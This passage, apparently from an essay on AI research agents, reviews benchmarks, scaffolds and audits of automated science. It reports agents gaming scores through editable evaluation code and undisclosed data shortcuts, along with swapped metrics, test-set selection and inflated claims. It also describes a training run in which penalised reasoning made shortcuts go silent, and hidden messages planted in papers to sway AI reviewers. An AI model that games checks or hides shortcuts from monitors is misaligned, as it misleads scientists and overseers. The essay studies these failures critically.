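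1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and a model one unit better has a 73% chance.

They then used these abilities, along with the task and the scaffold, to predict success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. With only three models, however, the ability score can also reflect any other difference between them, such as how reliably they follow a format.

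The 1.5% is also misleading because it reflects the average effect of switching scaffolds. None of the eight statistical models they compared allows that effect to differ between base models, but in the raw scores it differs greatly. The averages below come from the published results, with each of 17 combinations of task and difficulty counted equally.

| Base model | ReAct | Structured tool calls |
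|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% |

GPT-OSS-120B is by far the worst model with ReAct but beats GPT-4o with structured tool calls, and its score on the catalyst surfaces rises from 0% to 100%. The likely cause is formatting, since 41% of its traces contained malformed responses, such as a missing closing tag, which the scaffolds did not try to repair. This shows that the wrong scaffold can stop a capable model from working at all, but not that a scaffold can improve reasoning.

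Both scaffolds were also very simple. Neither kept a list of hypotheses or checked them against the data, and Ríos-García and colleagues say that their scores apply to minimal scaffolds, not to what is achievable in general. They base their broader claim partly on another experiment, in which they started new runs with steps copied from earlier ones. One or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate when the agent had to train a prediction program. For spectra, ions and synthesis plans, only a nearly complete solution helped. When they copied most of a failed run on spectra or ions, the agents rarely recovered from the wrong reasoning, and success fell to 12% or less. But copying earlier steps into a prompt is quite different from adding software that tests each hypothesis.

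### Succeeding every time

Benchmarks often report Pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Ríos-García and colleagues also report Pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

Pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

An agent that solves a task half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 3% chance of succeeding in all five. For spectra and ions, Pass^*k*, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, fell below 0.05 by *k* = 4 to 6.

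The steep fall is roughly what we should expect from an agent that succeeds about half the time. Ríos-García and colleagues also took the copied steps from tasks that agents had solved in 20% to 80% of runs, which made such a fall likely. The measure is still useful because, without a checker to pick out the successful attempt, a scientist who runs an agent once can't tell a good run from a bad one. Even a 90% success rate gives only a 53% chance of six successes in a row. If there is such a checker, pass@*k* is the right measure.

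### Does a correct result need a scientific process?

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that how an agent reaches its answer matters even when the answer is right. In philosophy, knowledge traditionally requires justification as well as true belief. If an agent reaches the right answer while ignoring contrary evidence, nobody knows how reliable it will be on the next problem. Assessing only its final answers would not reveal that it had ignored the evidence.

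The opposite view is that justification can come from outside the agent. FunSearch's language model did not reach its record cap set by careful reasoning, but a simple check showed that the set was valid. Human scientists also get ideas from guesses and accidents, and their colleagues judge those ideas by the evidence for them rather than by their origin.

The second view is right whenever a check covers the whole claim. It works less well for most empirical research, because the agent's process determines what evidence exists. If an agent never looks for results that could refute its hypothesis, its record contains no serious tests, and a careful reader can't make up for the missing experiments. So it is more worrying that only 7% of traces had several independent tests than that 68% had an unused result. This also suggests that a better scaffold should make the agent run experiments that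 could prove its hypothesis wrong.

### Choosing an experiment that separates hypotheses

Suppose an agent is studying an enzyme that turns a substrate into a product, and a second chemical slows the reaction down. There are two possible explanations. The inhibitor may compete with the substrate for the same place on the enzyme, or it may disable the enzyme whether or not the substrate is there. If *S* is the amount of substrate and the agent adds a fixed dose of inhibitor, the rates might be

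competing: 10*S* / (2 + *S*)

disabling: 10*S* / (2(1 + *S*))

In this invented example, the rate without the inhibitor is 10*S* / (1 + *S*).

| Substrate | No inhibitor | If it competes | If it disables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 4.8 |

The two explanations predict almost the same rate when there is little substrate, so even many repeats of that experiment would teach the agent very little. One measurement with plenty of substrate can tell them apart, because the competing inhibitor would lose nearly all its effect while the disabling one would still halve the rate.

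Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026) built a system around this idea in *LLM-AutoSciLab*. A small language model proposes many hypotheses, and a larger one, GPT-4o-mini, turns them into a main hypothesis, some alternatives and a range of conditions worth testing. While confidence is low, the software picks the experiment for which the hypotheses' predictions differ most. After each result, it refits the formulas with PySR, an equation-fitting program. It also repeats the fit on resampled data and lowers its confidence if the formula comes out different each time.

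### Laws that no textbook contains

A model may appear to discover a law that it has memorised. NewtonBench, one of the benchmarks Kabra and colleagues used, avoids this by altering the laws of physics. An agent might choose two masses and a distance, and receive the force between them. Suppose the force is 8 at a distance of 1. Under Newton's law of gravity, it would be 2 at a distance of 2. If the agent measures 1 instead, the force in this world falls with the cube of the distance, and an agent that relies on memory will get the law wrong.

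| Method | Found the right formula | Predicted accurately |
|---|---|---|
| PySR alone | 24.1% | 74.5% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 24.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 6.5% | 7.4% |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 67.6% | 81.5% |

PySR predicted nearly as well as LLM-AutoSciLab but found the right formula about a third as often. In one puzzle, for example, the hidden law combined a spring-like force that pulls an object back towards its resting position with a damping force that depends on speed in an unusual way. PySR fitted the data closely by adding a sine wave that wasn't in the law. GPT-4o-mini alone gave the textbook formula for a spring and missed the damping. Damping has little effect at low speed, so slow measurements hardly distinguish the textbook formula from the true one. LLM-AutoSciLab found both parts, estimating one coefficient as 0.4915 (the true value was 0.5) and the exponent in the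 damping term to within about 1%.

LLM-AutoSciLab's gain over GPT-4o-mini alone combines the effects of several changes, including adding PySR. Removing only the selection of experiments by disagreement was the more informative test, and it lowered performance substantially on all three benchmarks. On NewtonBench, the best of the other methods that chose their own experiments needed 2.6 to 3.1 times as many experiments to match LLM-AutoSciLab.

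The result for enzymes is less convincing. LLM-AutoSciLab found the right formula in 35.1% of tasks, against 31.6% for Bayesian experimental design, a statistical method. Those percentages fit 20 of 57 tasks and 12 of 38, so Kabra and colleagues seem to have scored the two on different sets. The statistical method did better on the easy tasks. The simulated experiments also had no noise, whereas in a real laboratory a single measurement at high substrate concentration might be wrong.

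### Checking every hypothesis against every result

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), published in late November, presents EpiCompass, the scaffold that most directly addresses the failures in the April study. The agent must write each hypothesis as a program that predicts an experiment's outcome. After every new result, the software runs all the hypotheses on all the experiments so far and records whether each result supports, conflicts with or has no bearing on each hypothesis.

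The language model reads this record and rates how credible each hypothesis is. When it needs a new hypothesis, it proposes four and picks one based on how well it fits the evidence and whether it opens a new direction. The first time the agent submits an answer, the scaffold presents the whole record again, and the agent can confirm the answer, change it or run more experiments. Takahara and Mizoguchi's registry also tracked hypotheses, but it left the agent to judge whether the evidence was sound. Here a program makes part of that judgment, so the agent can't simply overlook a conflict.

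Yu and colleagues compared EpiCompass with ReAct on three base models, with the same limits on experiments.

| Base model | NewtonBench, ReAct | NewtonBench, EpiCompass | Enzymes, ReAct | Enzymes, EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 60.9% | 64.2% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 53.0% | 87.7% | 90.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 66.5% | 72.1% | 69.1% | 85.2% |

The scores improved in all six comparisons. Yu and colleagues also classified the errors in 243 NewtonBench runs with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The share of runs in which the agent recognised contrary evidence but kept its belief fell from 15.7% to 9.5%. Claims that the agent's own data did not support fell from 25.1% to 19.8%. The scaffold did less to broaden the search. The share of runs that explored too narrow a set of ideas fell from 16.9% to 14.8%.

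EpiCompass's accuracy on NewtonBench fell from 60.9% to 57.7% without the belief updates, to 54.6% when the final check was also removed, and to 47.8% when the agent also stopped choosing among four candidate ideas. Proposing several ideas therefore accounts for about half the gain. A simpler method that also picks from four candidates, but has no record of how each one fits the data, scored only 49.9%, so proposing several ideas helps more when the agent can see that record.

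A third benchmark, DiscoverPhysics, scores prediction and explanation separately. The agent watches particles move in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics, then submits a law of motion and an explanation in words. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, EpiCompass cut the prediction error from 0.121 to 0.012, but the explanation score fell slightly, from 0.539 to 0.506. Even with EpiCompass, that model passed only 15.2% of single attempts, and the other two models passed 3.0%.

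So Ríos-García and colleagues were too pessimistic about scaffolds. Software can reduce some of the failures they described, at least where a hypothesis can be written as a program. That is natural for a force law or a reaction rate, but much harder for a claim like Robin's, that helping retinal cells clear waste will slow a disease. It also matters that the scaffold enforces the check, as The Little Scientist's worksheet does, rather than leaving it as an instruction in the prompt.

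### Do teams of agents do better?

Another way to improve a scaffold is to add more agents. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of agents, usually nine, with no central agent directing them. Three analysts propose experiments and the other six agents run them. The agents criticise one another's proposals on a shared forum, keep a list of dead ends, and form new groups when progress stops.

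On 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, the team ranked on average above 74.4% of public leaderboard entries, compared with 66.1% for a single agent in the autoresearch style. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the same amount of computing for experiments. But scores varied widely between tasks, and the standard errors of 6.2 and 7.4 points are almost as large as the 8.3-point gap. The averages alone do not establish that the team is better, though comparing the two systems task by task could give a clearer answer. The team also used more tokens, so some of the gain may come from extra thinking rather than teamwork.

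A second comparison used autoresearch's own task, training a small language model for five minutes. The team reached a score of about 0.978 after 34 experiments, and the single agent needed 65. Both then started from a program that the team had already improved. The team recorded seven further improvements in 93 experiments, though one was only a new measurement of the starting program's score, and the single agent recorded none in 100. Together, the seven lowered the score by just 0.5%, from 0.9777 to 0.9730. The first changed the order of two operations inside the network, which the single agent never tried, so the team does seem to have searched more widely.

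The best evidence for the team comes from predicting protein measurements. Gao and colleagues ran each system three times, with the same starting prediction method and the same number of experiments. Predictions from the team's methods had an average correlation of 0.838 with the data, compared with 0.809 for the single agent's, and this gap was much larger than the differences between runs of the same system. When they applied the team's best method unchanged to all 217 datasets in a standard collection, the average correlation was 0.700, up from 0.657 with the original method. The team had developed its method on only one of those datasets, so this is a real improvement, but a single agent might have found something similar.

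It is less clear which features of the team matter. On a task about how drugs bind to proteins in blood plasma, the correlation fell from 0.873 to 0.714 when Gao and colleagues stopped the agents from commenting on one another's work, but only to 0.784 when they removed both the comments and the shared records. Removing both should hurt performance at least as much as removing the comments alone, so chance probably explains part of these differences.

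### The same software with different models

Lange and colleagues conclude from their ablations that reliable autonomous research depends on the software that coordinates the agents as well as on the base model. They also ran The Agentic Scientist with four coding tools, the programs through which a model edits files and runs commands. With the same base model, the choice of tool made little difference to the automated reviewer's scores, and no tool was consistently best. OpenCode, for example, ranked lowest with GPT-5.6 Sol and highest with Claude Opus 5. The rest of the pipeline stayed the same, so the comparison covers only one layer of the software.

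Changing the model had a larger effect than changing the software around it. On the task of answering questions about a document that was not in the prompt, the runs with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came close to a perfect score within 40 rounds, while a run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed below 50%. Each model used a different coding tool and ran only once, but the other comparisons suggest that the tool was not the main reason for the gap.

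The enzyme benchmark allows a rough comparison between the effect of the model and that of the software around it. GPT-4o-mini solved none of the tasks on its own, and LLM-AutoSciLab raised the share with accurate predictions to 50.9%. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 87.7% with only ReAct. The two studies used different sets of tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a newer model in a simple loop appears to beat an old model in an elaborate one. Gemini's high score left little room for improvement, and EpiCompass raised the number of correct answers from 71 to 73 out of 81. On NewtonBench, where the same model got only 37.7% of the laws right with ReAct, EpiCompass added 15 points.

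## How do wrong findings get through, and who can catch them?

Yu and colleagues could count every wrong law their agents submitted because NewtonBench has an answer key. In real research, somebody has to notice the mistake without one. Outside researchers spotted the problems with the A-Lab's powders, and OpenAI found the sign error in its mathematics papers only after releasing them.

Most false findings come about in ways that were common long before language models. A researcher compares a new method with a weak baseline, lets test data leak into training, picks a convenient metric, reports the best of many runs, cites a paper that doesn't exist, or claims more than the results show. An agent can do the same things much faster, and its papers read equally well whether or not the experiment worked.

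### A test with a known ceiling

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) looked for hidden faults in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the template-free version of The AI Scientist. It used an invented task so that the base models could not have seen it in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, accepted or rejected under a hidden rule, such as one requiring exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The system has to build a program that learns the rule from examples, test the program and write a paper about it.

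If test data leaks into training, a program can score well by memorising the answers. The AI Scientist's early language experiments had a similar fault. To look for such leaks, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels without telling the systems. Even a program that has learned the rule perfectly gets the flipped items wrong, so it should score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score means something is wrong with the experiment.

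Each system completed 20 runs, and neither trained on the test data. But four of The AI Scientist's runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. In those runs and one other, it used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper. According to its logs, it generated new data in one of those runs to make training or prototyping faster. That run scored 66%, below the 70% ceiling, so a reader who saw only the score would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

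### Convenient datasets and metrics

Luo and colleagues also made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, replaced their names with random codes, shuffled the list and asked each system to pick four. When the list included the best previous score on each dataset, 47.1% of The AI Scientist's choices came from the easiest of five levels. Without those scores, 18.0% did, about what random choice would give. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. This does not favour easy datasets, because the order was random, but it is still a poor way to design a study.

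For the choice of metric, they defined two equally reasonable measures. One is an accuracy that gives more weight to items with many different shapes:

(sum of *c* over the items the program gets right) / (sum of *c* over all items)

where *c* is the number of different shapes in an item. If a program gets an item with four shapes right and an item with one shape wrong, its ordinary accuracy is 50% but its shape-weighted accuracy is 4/5, or 80%. The other measure does the same for colours. Luo and colleagues then corrupted the test labels so that one measure would come out worse than the other, and waited to see whether the systems would report only the better one.

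They found no evidence that either system did this deliberately, but the choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, even when it was the worse of the two. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist replaced both measures in 16 of its 40 runs with something else, such as its training loss or a metric of its own. An arbitrary metric does less harm than a flattering one, because it will sometimes make a method look worse than it is. But a reader can learn almost nothing from training loss about how a program will do on new data.

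### The best of twenty

Suppose an agent tries 20 changes that make no difference and tests each one at the usual 5% significance level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Autoresearch can run 100 experiments overnight. If none of the tested changes has a real effect and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 99.4%. If the paper describes only the most successful experiment, the reader sees one significant result and assumes a 5% risk of error.

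There are two standard corrections. The agent can divide the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 5% to 0.25% and brings the overall risk of a false positive back to about 5%. Or it can repeat the winning experiment on new data. A false positive will survive that only one time in twenty, so the risk falls from 64% to about 3%. To apply the first correction to a published result, readers need to know how many experiments the agent ran.

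Test scores have the same problem. If 20 programs each guess yes or no on 1,000 items, the best of them will score about 53% on average, even though none has learned anything. Machine learning researchers therefore use a separate validation set to choose between programs, and use the test set only once, at the end.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the two systems follow this rule. They took sets of five candidate studies from real runs, in which the candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores and had each system choose again. The table gives the share of 200 trials in which each system picked each candidate.

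| Candidate | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist, original | The AI Scientist, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same way both times. The AI Scientist picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores about half the time, because that candidate now had the best test score. In an ordinary project the three scores mostly agree, so choosing by test score usually does less damage than this experiment suggests. The scaffold can easily prevent this by hiding the test scores until the system has chosen.

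### Four attempts at a paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, follows four research ideas from start to finish. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, all models from 2025.

| Idea | What happened |
|---|---|
| Players of the card game Hanabi who have never met learn each other's signals | The code kept returning to an outdated library, and two runs produced only a skeleton of the method |
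| A program plans ahead by tree search in a world with random events | The agent dropped the tree search, and the test was too easy to show a difference |
| A program learns to predict what an image model would notice in a scene, instead of every pixel | An error in the baseline led the agent to simplify the code again and again |
| A detector spots attempts to get around a chatbot's safety training by how much its answers vary | The study found that the detector fails, and a conference accepted the paper |

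The second attempt went wrong in several ways. Training was so slow that the agent completed less than 1% of the steps in an hour. The agent treated the delay as a bug and replaced the tree search, which was the point of the study, with a standard method. The test was a simulated walk across a frozen lake with holes in it, and both the new program and the baseline almost never fell in. The agent also ran the test with only one random seed. The pipeline's evaluation agent later noticed that the method no longer matched its name and that the test could not answer the question.

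In another case, an agent went ahead with a comparison although its baseline performed 95% below the published level. Suppose the published method scores 100 points and the agent's copy scores 5. If a new method scores 10, a paper can truthfully report that it doubled the baseline's score, even though it scores only a tenth as high as the published method.

Trehan and Chopra sort the problems into six recurring failures. The agents fell back on familiar tools from their training data, simplified the method when it got hard, and lost track of earlier decisions. They also lacked practical knowledge of the field, designed weak experiments, and declared success too early. This last failure occurred because the agents that judged the results often read the coding agent's summary instead of the raw logs, so one optimistic summary became the evidence for the next stage. Drafts described the work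 as "the first ever paper" on its subject or as a seminal contribution.

The fourth paper went to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. One human and three AI reviewers all supported it, and it passed the organisers' code audit. But people played a larger part than the conference's checklist suggests. The checklist describes their role in the writing as a "sanity check" and minor copy-editing, while Trehan and Chopra also describe two rounds of editing with the agent, the second to tone down its claims. A person also had to point out that some of the experiment's output was degenerate, because the agents had not.

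Four ideas with one implementation each are too few to estimate how often agents fail, but they show how a false claim can develop gradually. The agent that replaced the tree search did not invent any results, and each of its changes made the program run better.

### Citations

Software can catch most invented references, such as the web addresses that "deep research" agents made up, by trying to open the address or looking the paper up in a database.

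A citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch, because somebody has to read the paper. The researchers who corrected The Agentic Scientist's conference paper read the cited work. A bad citation usually doesn't invalidate the experiment, but it can make an old idea look new or a guess look like an established fact.

### Score gaming and silent shortcuts

Research agents have unusual opportunities to game their scores because they often write, or can edit, the program that evaluates them. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) describes a project in which, according to its documentation, editable evaluation code led to gaming that stopped only after the developers changed the system's structure.

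The rates vary widely with the task. Score gaming affected two of three Kimi K3 runs on The Agentic Scientist's mathematics task. Four of The AI Scientist's 20 runs in the experiment with flipped labels reported scores that were impossible on the data supplied. Luo and colleagues attribute those scores to a feedback mechanism that favours quick, high-scoring solutions.

Reading the trace can help catch shortcuts, since models often mention them in their reasoning, but training can weaken this defence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related words appeared, fell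 by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the first figure is. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, and the total rose by 26%, it took 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. A team that only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though the number of silent shortcuts had quadrupled.

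In a similar run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Traces are still worth reading, since even at the end of that run, nearly two-thirds of the model's shortcuts were still mentioned in them. But an admission in a trace is much stronger evidence than the absence of one, and scientists who use a commercial model usually can't find out whether its training put pressure on its reasoning. The rest of the trace is more dependable because the scaffold records the tool calls, the code and the changes to files. If the model edits the evaluation program, the edit is in the log even when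 the reasoning doesn't mention it.

### What developers publish

Readers can check logs only if they have them. In August 2026, Ding and colleagues published an audit of 24 runnable research systems, based on the papers' full text and any released code.

| Disclosed | Systems |
|---|---|
| At least one point where people step in | 21 (88%) |
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How the developers selected the results | 16 (67%) |
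| Random seeds or traces | 9 (38%) |
| A method for checking that ideas are new | 9 (38%) |

Most developers let others run their system, but few provide what a reader would need to reconstruct the run behind a particular result. Ding and colleagues did not try to run the code, so the share of systems that others can use may be lower than 83%.

Only one of the nine closed-loop systems in the audit had an externally validated check inside its loop. Ding and colleagues count a loop as validated only if a physical measurement or an independent checker, not the system's own score, decides whether the next hypothesis changes. The system that passed was CAMEO, a materials laboratory from 2020 that uses no language model and picks each experiment based on the last measurement. In seven of the other eight, an internal score or a fitted number triggered the next step, and in the eighth the developers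 claimed a loop without showing how it worked. ChatBattery, which uses a language model, came close to passing, but its laboratory tested only the final candidate.

Such a system may still exist. Nineteen of the 24 systems in the sample do AI research, and Ding and colleagues added some of the others by hand for contrast. The sample doesn't include the Ginkgo experiments, in which GPT-5 received the measured protein yields after every round. Those come close to meeting the definition, although GPT-5 was improving recipes more than testing hypotheses. The definition is also strict enough to exclude LLM-AutoSciLab, which revises its formulas after each experiment on a benchmark's hidden law.

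The coding is uncertain too. One person coded all the systems, and a second recoded ten of them using only the abstracts. They agreed on 90% of the entries for released material, but only 60% of those for novelty checks and selection and 50% of those for level of autonomy. The figures for code and seeds are therefore fairly reliable, but another reader might count a different number of closed loops.

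Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin looked at a wider range of projects, 139 public code repositories, and recorded what decides whether each accepts a result. A program decided in 48, a language model in 33 and a combination of the two in 19. The other 39 had no such check, though some are libraries and other tools that don't produce findings of their own. A language model drafted the records, but Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin compared 44 of them with the code and found that it contradicted none.

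### Can a model reviewer find planted errors?

Luo and colleagues tested how much the missing logs matter. For each of their four faults (an unsuitable dataset, leaked test data, a misused metric and selection by test score), they assembled 200 projects from the two systems, half with the fault and half without. Where real examples were scarce, they planted the fault. To plant a leak, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and altered the logs to match. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged each project, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

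| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable dataset | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The reviewer did no better than about chance when it saw only the paper. A better model might not do much better, because a paper that reports one good run out of 20 contains no evidence of the other 19. Seeing more than the paper helped the reviewer most with leaks, which are visible in the code.

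Even with everything available, the reviewer missed 22% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. If 20 of 100 papers had a particular fault, the reviewer would flag about 16 of them and 24 of the sound ones, so only 40% of its warnings would be right. That accuracy is good enough for deciding which papers a person should look at first, but not for rejecting papers automatically.

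The prompt made the test easier by telling the reviewer which fault to look for and giving it rules for spotting that fault. The logs also recorded the planted leaks accurately, and a fault that leaves no sign in the logs would be harder to find. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small, fast model in 2025, and current models would probably do better with the same logs.

Most model reviewers in use today score finished papers, and they tend to be generous. The survey *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) reports that language models often score the output of AI scientists higher than people do. At Agents4Science, the most favorable of the three AI reviewers gave the accepted paper a 6 and found no significant weaknesses. The human reviewer gave it a 4 and pointed out that the paper had mostly tested simple baselines. Luo and colleagues also note that some researchers have hidden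 messages in their papers to influence AI reviewers, often successfully. An automated scientist that learns from a reviewer's scores might find similar tricks.

### Replication and preregistration

The simplest replication is to run the same code again with new random seeds. This exposes lucky results, but it also reproduces every bug. For example, rerunning CodeScientist's program, which never used its map, would have produced the same false conclusion. A separate agent that wrote its own program from the paper's description would probably have used the map and got a different result.

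Such an agent needs to be independent enough not to repeat the first agent's errors. Trehan and Chopra found that their coding agent went back to an outdated library after being told to use another, because it took unrelated errors as evidence that the replacement was wrong. A second agent with the same base model might well make the same mistake, and the matching results would then look like confirmation. A different base model and fresh data should help, but there is little direct evidence on how many errors this would catch. The nearest comparison is the final review of CodeScientist's discoveries, but a person led it.

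Preregistration means writing down the hypothesis, metric, baseline and number of runs before seeing any results. It suits agents well because the scaffold can store the plan with a time stamp and block experiments until there is a plan. The aerospace system mentioned at the beginning already requires a numerical threshold for failure, set in advance. A fixed plan would make it obvious if an agent ran 20 experiments and reported one. In the study of tree search, having the original hypothesis also helped the evaluation agent see that the method had changed.

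But an agent can ignore a plan. The AI Scientist replaced the specified metrics in 40% of its runs, even though they were in its instructions. The scaffold therefore has to enforce the plan, for example by computing the chosen metric with a program that the agent can't edit. A preregistered study can still have a bug or a baseline that is far too weak.

### The time it takes people to check

Human reviewers can ask questions that nobody thought to put in the plan, but they are unreliable when they see only the paper, as the outside review of CodeScientist's discoveries showed. Experts also find it hard to tell in advance which ideas will work. Ding and colleagues describe a study in which specialists rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than human experts' ideas. When researchers later carried out both kinds of ideas, the results did not support the high ratings.

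There is little published information on how long careful checking takes. Trehan and Chopra list the points at which people stepped in but not the hours they spent. We can make a rough estimate for Kosmos, which writes about 42,000 lines of code per run. At 300 lines an hour, which is quick for someone looking for subtle errors, a reviewer would need 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks, to read all of it. If the reviewer finds a serious mistake, they also need to recheck the analyses that depend on it.

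Checking a random sample takes much less work. If one statement in five is wrong, as in the Kosmos reports that experts checked, someone who traces ten random statements back to the code or the source has an 89% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The reader can then judge how far to trust the report as a whole, but not which of the other statements are wrong. Anyone who plans to build on a particular finding still has to check that finding in full.

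## How much research can be handed over today, and what limits the rest?

Even with good agents, people spend time choosing the question and checking the result. AI research is the best-measured example of what agents can take over, because nearly all of it happens on computers and companies can log what their agents do. It is also close to a best case for automation, since many of its experiments produce a score and researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow.

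### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On September 6, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met it. The paper defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded itself. The definition is also fairly modest, because a person still has to choose the task, specify it and steer the agent. But OpenAI's announcement includes figures that outsiders could not have collected.

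By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 hours for every hour people worked. Before June, they had run for fewer hours than people worked. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing studies, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the results. Use of the agents grew in every phase between January and August. Code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring training runs have grown a lot since. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because so few people came.

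High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output tokens OpenAI counted. That share may understate how much planning was handed over, because a decision to abandon a project takes a paragraph while the project's code may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says people still set its priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

OpenAI used an automatic classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July for both short and long tasks. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, so these figures are weak evidence about research in which success is hard to recognise.

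OpenAI published new figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. Some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on agents.

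### Effort and progress

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the 3.1 agent-workdays as research output, but the figure measures how long agents ran. A researcher who leaves four agents running for six hours adds three agent-workdays to the total, even if none of them finds anything. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had more computing power by then, and an agent that chooses its experiments badly will need more of them. OpenAI expects the pace of research to increase less than these numbers.

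METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that AI might be about doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Outsiders can't check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

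METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had an AI model, so this is the gain from a newer model on one task. The gain over working without AI could be quite different.

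### Choosing good experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model chooses its experiments and learns from them, a skill that counting code and experiments doesn't measure. It has eight open-ended tasks in AI research, on topics such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn have kept the tasks secret so that future models can't train on them.

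The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The model then designs the next experiment. Each attempt has 40 hours on a single H100, a chip for training AI models, spread over at most 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The experts used the same coding agent under the same limits, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Because the same agent does all the programming, neither the models nor the experts gain an advantage from being better programmers.

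The main score is the compute multiplier:

chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the model needed

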